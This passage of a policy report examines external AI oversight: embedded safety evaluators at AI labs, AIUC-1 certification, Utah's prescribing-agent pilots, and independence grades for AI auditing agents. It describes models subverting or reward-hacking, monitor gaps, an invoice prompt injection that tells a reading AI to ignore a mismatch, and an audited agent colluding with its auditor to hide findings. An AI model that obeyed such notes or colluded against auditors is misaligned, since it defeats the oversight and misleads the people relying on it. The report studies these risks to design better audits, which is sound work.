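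- training did not reward subversion;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- if a model reasoned about subversion, the company would be able to detect it.

An auditor could reach an opinion on claims like these because each could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

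Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study whether OpenAI's own tests reliably detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, and that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. They will use a handful of models and read selected tests and many old transcripts, and they can ask for more. OpenAI will decide on each request, and Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

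Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and the work could still make the models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an audit.

The table compares the main terms.

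| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assessments of risk from Anthropic's models and practices | A separate, agreed project for each assessor |
| Access | Six people with nearly the same systems as the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none for independent assessments | METR has the same policy; Transluce takes none, but OpenAI pays for computing |
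| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information in the November reports; METR may disclose the effect on its findings | Confidential information; Apollo Research and Transluce may explain the effect on theirs |
| Delay | METR published two reports three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
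| Ending the arrangement | No law requires Anthropic to continue it | Pilots of six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, with no legal duty to renew |

In the principles it issued in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before a report is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable if publication would reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company broke a promise.

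The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. The model that did most of the damage in July was internal-only. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but it could not tell the public. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce says the committee is independent of the company's managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation responsible for the problem.

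### Talking to employees

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, an engineer asked the right question about the faulty sensor, and colleagues settled it without telling the regulator. An embedded evaluator might hear such a doubt in casual conversation. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish it only if Apollo established the fact independently or got OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

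Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and publish what it found. If the records were missing, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account before publishing it. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives managers some control over what the public learns from their staff.

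Critics object that assessors will find it hard to talk to employees at all. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which would give an employee with something embarrassing to report good reason to stay away.

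OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its frontier assurance lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They may well get that access within each project, but this is not what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but he reaches the same conclusion.

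### How METR proposes to measure misbehaviour

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed a two-step method for assessing a company's agents. Evaluators first survey the misbehaviour the company has already recorded, then test whether that record understates the risk. For this, METR asks for transcripts, model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) and computing capacity.

A hypothetical example shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts in a month, and its monitoring software flags 50 for serious misbehaviour. The evaluators read those 50 and learn what kinds of things go wrong. They then find three more serious cases in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts. That suggests about 300 unflagged cases in the million, so the company's record contains only about one serious case in seven.

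If the evaluators read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and found no serious cases, there could still be as many as 300 in the million. To rule out more than about 30 with the usual 95% confidence, they would have to read 100,000. People can't read that many closely, so the evaluators would need AI models to search them and computing capacity to run those models.

Sampling also can't reveal what an agent would do in a situation it hasn't encountered. With a checkpoint, evaluators can put the model into new situations, such as an impossible task with a way to cheat, and run each one hundreds of times. They can also test older checkpoints to see when in training a bad behavior appeared, which might point to a cause that a test of the finished model would miss.

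OpenAI's agreement with METR provides some of the checkpoints, training and testing transcripts, and OpenAI monitoring records for the chosen training run. The results will depend partly on whether that run is typical. If the worst behaviour happened in a smaller run, METR could miss it even if its work is excellent.

Even with good data, it is unclear what level of misbehaviour should count as a failure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores may only show that the model learned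 in training to do well on the tests.

Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that many researchers can debate it and work out standards. The embedded evaluators can help by identifying which evidence is informative. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and the field cannot develop standards from evidence that only six people have seen.

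### Access that the company can withdraw

The best argument for voluntary access is how much it has already produced. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the period they studied. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. When it takes effect, the Illinois audit law will give auditors documents but no express right to test a model or question an engineer.

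Trust probably explains part of this depth. A company may be more willing to show raw reasoning and unfinished internal reports to people who want to understand a problem than to an official collecting evidence for a fine. The evaluators can also change their questions as they learn, without waiting for a court to decide what a statute allows.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says METR has too few staff for the job, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

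The last point is true partly because so few people understand these systems, and a government inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group. The point about revocable access is harder to answer. METR's refusal of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator also needs access to do its work, and only the company can grant it. In Gujarat, auditors reported what plant operators wanted so that they would be hired again the next year. An unpaid evaluator that wants access to next year's models has a similar but weaker incentive to please the company.

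So far, there is little sign that evaluators have given in to it. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after the report on its monitoring. NPR notes that METR's findings about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, which the company probably did not welcome. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny that autumn, and ending the access would have looked very bad. Neither has yet faced a report that would stop an important release.

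The evaluators' right to describe the limits of their work gives them some protection. If OpenAI refuses Transluce a set of transcripts, the public will learn of the refusal, which should make OpenAI more reluctant to refuse. The protection is weaker when a pilot simply ends. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and OpenAI could let the plan lapse without refusing any particular request.

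## Certificates and staged approval for agents already at work

METR and Apollo Research study the companies that train AI models, but a clinic also needs to know whether the agent it uses is safe. A private certifier can test that agent against a published standard, such as AIUC-1. Alternatively, a regulator can let the agent treat a few patients under close review and relax the review in stages, as Utah is doing with two agents that prescribe medicines. Most of the reviewing physicians in Utah's pilots answer to the company under review. Even if they found no mistakes in 500 prescriptions, the agent could be making a serious error with one patient in 200.

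### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The AIUC-1 standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for AI agents. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, calls it the first security, safety and reliability standard for agents. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a guide to software quality, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of one small company.

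The six parts of AIUC-1 cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. The accountability part, for example, calls for logs and human oversight of an agent's actions. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for accountants and holds a certificate, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. In a test of an agent that renews prescriptions, a patient might insist that a doctor has just doubled the dose by phone. A separate audit firm reviews the company's policies and procedures. BSI offers this review (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

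AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter, but the audit firm reviews the company's procedures only once a year. Suppose a clinic's supplier passes both in January and stops checking referred cases in February. The agent might still refer the right patients in the April test, even though nobody looks at the referral queue until the audit firm's next review the following January. Quarterly tests can also miss changes to the agent, since a supplier that updates it every week could release about 12 new versions between tests.

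A company seeking a certificate has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company with ten agents can choose which one to certify, and with which tools and data connections. A hospital buying an agent therefore needs to check that the certificate covers that agent, connected to the same kinds of records the hospital will use it with.

### How it fits with an accountant's report

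Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A "Type 2" report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, not just whether they existed on one day.

A SOC 2 report might show that only authorised staff can change the prescription agent's instructions, but it would not normally show whether the agent identifies a patient's new cough as a side effect of the pill. AIUC-1's tests of behaviour could fill part of that gap, but AIUC-1 is a general standard for agents and does not replace a clinical one.

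The two checks overlap enough for companies to combine them. Fieldguide holds both a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, and Sensiba, which does SOC 2 work, has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1. The AICPA also lets accountants add outside criteria to an examination, called a "SOC 2+" report, so one accountant could report on both sets of controls. The AICPA is updating its own criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI. If it does, some buyers may decide that a SOC 2 report is enough, even though it involves far less testing of how the agent behaves.

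### Insurance as a reason to test properly

AIUC earns money from certification and insurance, audit firms earn fees, and consultants charge companies for help preparing. Certified companies get something to show customers, and some of them may have helped shape the rules. The consortium behind the standard includes JP Morgan as well as Salesforce and Oracle, which sell agents, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is a member of the consortium. AIUC accredits the auditors, but the company under audit chooses among them, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one, as in Gujarat before the reform.

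Supporters think insurance can correct this, because whoever pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want accurate tests. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, calls this "skin in the game". AIUC offers cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London.

Suppose an insurer expects a typical certified agent to cause a $500,000 loss once in 50 years, or an average of $10,000 a year. If lax testing lets in agents that cause such a loss once in ten years, the average rises to $50,000 a year per agent, and the insurer loses money unless it charges far more. An auditor who receives a flat fee earns the same amount however often those losses occur.

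This argument is good but limited, because the insurer cares about losses it has to pay for. If a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer loses no more from a $100 million disaster than from a $1 million one. It also pays nothing when a patient feels dizzy for a month on the wrong dose and never connects this with the agent. AIUC's stake depends on how it shares losses with the Lloyd's insurers, since a company that collects fees while others pay the claims has less reason to be strict. Premiums also arrive before rare losses, so a lenient certifier can look successful for years.

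The incentive is a reason to expect fewer losses from certified agents, but only claims data could show whether they have fewer. Even a lower claim rate could mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer could get a better answer by offering free certification to a random half of its applicants and comparing the two halves' later claims.

### Utah's two prescribing agents

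State and federal laws do not normally allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah officials have waived the state's rules for the pilots, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Each waiver is a 12-month contract that both the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must sign (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*).

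Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 191 common medicines. Nolla Health's agent, launched in autumn 2026, goes further by starting new treatment, but only with acne creams and similar products for adults whose acne is not severe. It analyses face scans and questionnaire answers, then chooses from a fixed list of treatments. Both companies agreed to three stages.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
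|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every renewal for 250 patients | Physicians approve every prescription for 100 patients |
| Second | A physician reviews every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, for up to 500 patients |
| Third | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample |

Published accounts disagree about the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in Nolla's second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's blog post, describes reviews at least weekly, followed by a 10% sample each month.

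The differences over Doctronic are larger. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases will be checked in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires a review of every case. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians will check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement's figure is 250 patients in total. That would average 1.3 patients for each of the 191 medicines, so physicians might not see the agent renew some medicines at all before the second stage.

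### Who reviews, and what would stop a pilot

Doctronic's own physicians produced its published results. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is on the physician team overseeing its pilot. These are first-party checks, even though the state set the terms and reads the reports. Utah has also started an independent review of Doctronic's results. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla send patient data, without names, to outside auditors whom the state has vetted.

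The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. The company would then lose its protection from the licensing rules, which would in practice stop the agent from prescribing. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but does not set a passing score for any of them. Nolla has clearer targets of at least 95% agreement and no serious adverse events, and it needs written approval from the state before each new stage. A related pilot for mental-health medicines requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

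On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, and the board complained that nobody had consulted it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused a day later. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first stage, but less so for the later ones, which worried the board most. The board only advises the state. The state's AI office decides, and it is legally required to encourage innovation as well as protect the public. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group.

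Patients keep their right to sue in both pilots, and Nolla is not allowed to exclude liability for harm in its terms of service. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the agent, so its insurer has a financial reason to care about wrong renewals, whatever the state decides.

### What Doctronic has reported

In May 2026, Doctronic published results from its first five months. The agent recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed the rest and sided with the agent in about four, leaving two that neither physician would approve without more information. The company could therefore report that at least one physician had supported 97% of the agent's renewal recommendations.

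The 91% figure from the first physicians is more informative. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had disagreed, so the second review could only raise the score. If second physicians had also read the other 66 cases, they might have objected to some. Neither figure would meet the 98% target in the mental-health pilot if Utah counted agreement the same way.

The agent declined the other 28 renewal requests and referred them to a physician. The physicians thought it had been too cautious in about nine of these. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients who need their pills, but it would also change the agent the physicians had been checking.

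The reviewers judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered, so they could miss the same abnormal blood test. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. Doctronic argues that human clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the agent may be no worse informed than they are. Reviewers with access to the records could test that claim.

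About three months into the pilot, an official status report recorded no serious safety incidents and rated disagreements between the agent and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). There was no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to make the system fail had found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its agent's recommendations in real cases, but that figure comes from the company and predates the pilot.

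### What 500 faultless cases can show

If an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* cases without a serious error would happen less than 5% of the time.

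| Faultless cases | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Reviewing 100 prescriptions is enough to catch an agent that gets one in ten badly wrong, since the chance of seeing no such error would be less than 1 in 30,000. But a review of that size provides little evidence about rare errors. Even after 500 faultless cases, the agent could still harm one patient in 200 on average, or 250 people if it went on to treat 50,000.

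These figures also assume that the reviewer spots every error. If physicians notice only half of the errors, the highest plausible error rate after 500 apparently faultless cases doubles to 1.2%. The cases must also resemble the agent's later work. If 1% of patients take a dangerous combination of drugs, 500 cases will include about five such patients. An agent that mishandles 45% of these cases has a 5% chance of getting all five right. Tests on invented patients can include many more of them.

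The number of cases needed depends on how much harm an error could do. A 3% error rate may be tolerable if the usual result is a rash from an acne cream. But Doctronic's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. A mistake with either can be fatal, yet its agreement applies the same numbers to them as to vitamin D.

Sampling in the third stage can eventually catch errors that the first two missed. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them dangerously wrong, and physicians check a random 10%. The physicians have a 35% chance of missing all ten in the first month, but only about a 4% chance of missing all 30 over three months. By then, though, 30 patients would have received a dangerous prescription.

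The same rule limits what an insurer can learn from a year without claims. If it covered 60 agents that year, the true claim rate could still be 5% a year, or one claim for every 20 agents.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | AIUC-1 certificate | Utah's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Outsiders do the checking, but the company chooses the audit firm, and AIUC also sells insurance | Mostly company physicians, with a state office reading the results |
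| Speed | Thousands of simulated cases, with no need to wait for patients | At least 12 weeks for Nolla's first two stages; Doctronic was still in its first after about seven months |
| Updates | New technical tests at least quarterly; procedures reviewed yearly | Reviews of real cases continue, but Doctronic's agreement does not send a changed agent back to the first stage |
| Failure | The company can lose its certificate and customers, but may keep using the agent | The state can end the waiver |

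Utah has more power to act, but AIUC's checks are more independent of the company. The certificate's tests are better at finding rare failures that someone has anticipated, because a tester can create a thousand dangerous cases in a day. Reviews of real prescriptions can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as patients misunderstanding a question about their allergies.

A regulator could combine outside testing with staged approval. In Doctronic's pilot, outside testers found weaknesses during the same months that physicians rated the disputed cases as low risk. Utah could require outside testing before each new stage and after each major update. It could also return an updated agent to full physician review, perhaps for 100 patients if the agent prescribes acne cream and for several thousand if it renews blood thinners.

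## AI agents as outside auditors: one purchasing agent audited three ways

In the last stage of Utah's pilots, physicians read only a sample of the prescriptions. An outsider's auditing agent could read all of them every night. But if it runs on the same model as the prescription agent, it may misjudge the same patients, and its approval would add very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the size of this problem for an agent that checks a company's purchases. Under their assumptions, an outside firm with different technology would find and report at least 77% of each kind of fault that the purchasing agent missed, while one using the same model might report as little as 9%.

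### Checking every transaction

Financial auditors usually test samples because people can't check everything. If a company pays 10,000 invoices in a month and three are duplicates, an auditor who picks 100 at random has a 97% chance of missing all three. An auditing agent could compare every invoice with every other one.

US regulators have noticed this advantage. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of US-listed companies. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) quotes George Botic, then the board's acting chair, on AI "making it possible to officially analyze entire populations in certain scenarios". The law firm King & Spalding reports that audit firms are already testing full sets of journal entries, the individual records from which a company builds its accounts.

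The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, warns audit firms in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that AI may cover a whole population while providing less conclusive evidence about each item. A person who samples 100 invoices can phone the suppliers and look in the warehouse, while an agent that reads all 10,000 may only compare documents, and so would miss a well-forged delivery note. It probably makes sense to have the agent screen every invoice and people investigate the ones it flags, plus a random few that it doesn't.

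### When two agents miss the same fault

The purchasing agent in Ghanem and Al-Bander's example compares each invoice with the order and with the record of goods received. If the three don't match, it raises an exception. A dishonest supplier could add a note to an invoice telling any AI that reads it to ignore the mismatch, a trick called prompt injection. If the purchasing agent obeys the note, an auditing agent built on the same model may obey it too.

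The risk depends on how often the two agents fail together. Let each miss a share *p* of faults, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) measure the correlation between their misses, from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both miss a fault is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the purchasing agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults, the share that both miss depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, the auditing agent finds no faults that the purchasing agent didn't already find.

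Hiring more auditing agents helps less than one might expect. If *n* of them all have the same correlation with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents are worth slightly less than two.

Real models do make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones.

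All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is much less reliable than their agreement might suggest. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy.

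Auditing agents might overlap more or less than these judges did, because this test involved reading ambiguous sentences and newer models have since replaced several of the judges. But Kohli found nearly the same result on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a test of choosing the better of two answers, so the overlap is unlikely to be specific to one test.

Using different suppliers reduces the overlap without removing it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Two unrelated models, and perhaps a tired accountant, might all misread a smudged invoice in an unusual format.

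### Three grades and the weakest one

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of each audit from 0 to 3 on three separate questions. They argue that professional codes for accountants, which treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of personal and financial ties, are too crude for AI.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do the two share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
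|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the AI provider, who can rewrite the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | The provider, but only by inventing a record before anyone logs it |
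| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component; the auditor combines models from several vendors or uses fixed rules that anyone can rerun | Only someone who can break into the secure hardware that produced it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get a 3 for control, but it would get a 0 overall if that auditor used the company's own model to review the agent's account of its work.

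The lowest grade counts because a company seeking an undeserved good report needs only one weakness in the audit. A friendly auditor can sign anything, an auditor that shares the agent's blind spot will honestly find nothing, and false records can mislead even an excellent auditor. An average would hide the weakness, because two 3s and a 0 average 2.

The rules also discourage secrecy by capping the technology grade at 1 if either side refuses to disclose which model and tools it uses. The disclosure has to cover the configuration in use, because an installed safeguard can have the right name and version but most of its rules switched off.

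The grades also apply when an agent audits work that another AI produced for a company. PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* mentions reports that some companies plan to have AI write the first draft of their financial statements. If the auditor's agent runs on the same model that drafted the accounts, Ghanem and Al-Bander would give that audit a 0 for technology too.

### Records that reveal tampering

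Grade 2 for evidence requires the kind of signed, tamper-evident log that Nian and colleagues describe, plus an outside witness who regularly receives a mathematical fingerprint of the whole log. If someone later deletes an exception, the log will no longer match the witness's fingerprint.

The AI provider could still invent a record before logging it. To address this, Grade 3 requires the agent to run in a sealed part of a processor, which issues a signed statement identifying the exact code that is running. Only that code can access the key used to sign records. The auditor compares the statement with the published fingerprint of the approved code, checks the signature on each record that the opinion depends on, and confirms that the record was in the witnessed log.

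Even this scheme proves only which program ran, and the program could still have made a bad decision. Researchers have also found ways to attack sealed hardware. But the scheme is much stronger than an ordinary log, which is all the EU's AI Act requires.

Genuine records can also be incomplete, and a fingerprint of part of a file is evidence only about that part. Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, applied the three grades to its own register of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes.

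The same thing could happen to the purchasing agent if its database connection returned only the first 5,000 of 10,000 invoices. A second program that used the same connection would get the same 5,000, even if it contained no AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state, for each important record, whether the software finished reading, what the full set was, and what they left out and why. They report this alongside but separately from the grade, because an incomplete record and an altered one are different problems.

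### Auditing the purchasing agent

The model covers four faults:

- **Hidden instruction:** a supplier's note makes the purchasing agent suppress an exception.
- **Duplicate invoice:** a supplier bills twice, with altered payee details on the second invoice.
- **Rewritten log:** an employee deletes an exception after the agent has recorded it.
- **Secret coordination:** the purchasing agent and the auditing agent work together to hide a finding.

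The company could have the agent audited in three main ways. The cheapest is a self-report, in which the agent certifies its own work each month. In an internal audit, the company's audit team repeats the checks with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's ordinary logs. In an outside audit, a separate firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules, and records from sealed hardware.

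Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply three numbers to get the chance that an audit reveals a fault the purchasing agent missed. The first is 1 if usable evidence exists and 0 if it doesn't. The other two are the chance that the auditor catches the fault and the chance that the auditor reports it.

They assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by someone else reports all of them. They give self-review no credit. They also assume that 90% of the purchasing agent's misses have a cause that would make an auditing agent with the same technology miss them too. For an auditing agent at the top technology grade, the share is 5%. Each agent misses 10% of faults overall.

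Out of 10,000 faults, the purchasing agent misses 1,000. In the internal audit, the auditing agent also misses 900 of these, because they have causes that defeat both agents. It has only about a 1.1% chance of missing each of the other 100, because shared causes already account for most of its 10% miss rate, so it catches about 99. The team reports 60% of those, or about 59 of the original 1,000 (5.9%).

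This figure applies to hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. The internal audit scores zero on the other two faults because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an auditor needs tamper-evident records to find them. The table adds four other audits to the three main ones.

| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination | Worst case |
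|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
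| Regulator's auditor, different technology | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst case matters most when somebody is deliberately cheating, because they will choose the fault that the audit is least likely to reveal.

The other percentages come from the same multiplication. An auditing agent that uses very different technology catches 85.9% of the hidden instructions that fooled the purchasing agent. An outside firm reports 90% of those caught, or 77.3% of the total, and an internal team reports 60% of those caught, or 51.6% of the total. If the outside firm uses the company's own model family, it catches only 9.9% of the total and reports 8.9%.

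In the model, an internal team with good records and technology different from the agent's does almost six times as well in the worst case as an outside firm using the same AI model as the agent. A law that required an outside auditor but ignored the auditor's software could miss most of the benefit. Ignoring the records would be even worse, since even a regulator's auditor scores zero against an employee who can rewrite the log.

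### The percentages are assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these detection rates from inputs they chose rather than measuring them, and they warn against quoting the results as expected rates for a real system. When they varied the share of common misses from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The 77.3% also depends heavily on the 5% figure for common misses, which is the top of the range engineers expect for safety electronics of varied design. For AI from different vendors, Ghanem and Al-Bander use 46%, which they derived from Kohli's panel of judges. If 46% applied to the outside firm's AI models and the fixed rules still caught every duplicate invoice, the firm's worst case would fall to 45.8%. The firm would still do far better than the internal team with the same model family, but by a smaller margin.

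The assumption that the outside firm reports 90% of what it catches may be the most generous one. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants reported only about 12% as many illegal smoke readings as independent engineers found. Pollution auditors in India may be a poor guide to AI auditors, but if the outside firm reported only 12% of what it caught, its worst case would fall from 77.3% to about 10%. The finding that technology matters more than who pays therefore depends on assuming fairly honest auditors.

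Some of the zeros also understate what a real audit could catch, because the model leaves out anything the human auditors find for themselves. The zero for a rewritten log is right only if the log is the only evidence, and an employee who rewrites the agent's log probably can't rewrite the bank's records. An internal auditor who compared the two might notice a payment that should have triggered an exception.

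The model may overstate how many faults a large panel would miss. It assumes that all agents with the same technology miss certain faults, so adding more agents eventually stops helping. Taiko Toeda, who repeated the calculations, pointed out that a correlation between pairs of agents cannot show how many such faults exist. For agents from different vendors, the model predicts that nine reviewers would all miss the same 4.64% of faults. If faults simply vary in difficulty, the same correlation gives 0.94%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point and now treat their figure as an upper limit. Tests with at least three agents could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

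### Doubts about the minimum grades

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades for different levels of risk, which lawmakers might be tempted to copy into law. A high-risk use would need at least 2 on all three questions, and a safety-critical use would need at least 3 for control, 2 for technology and 3 for evidence.

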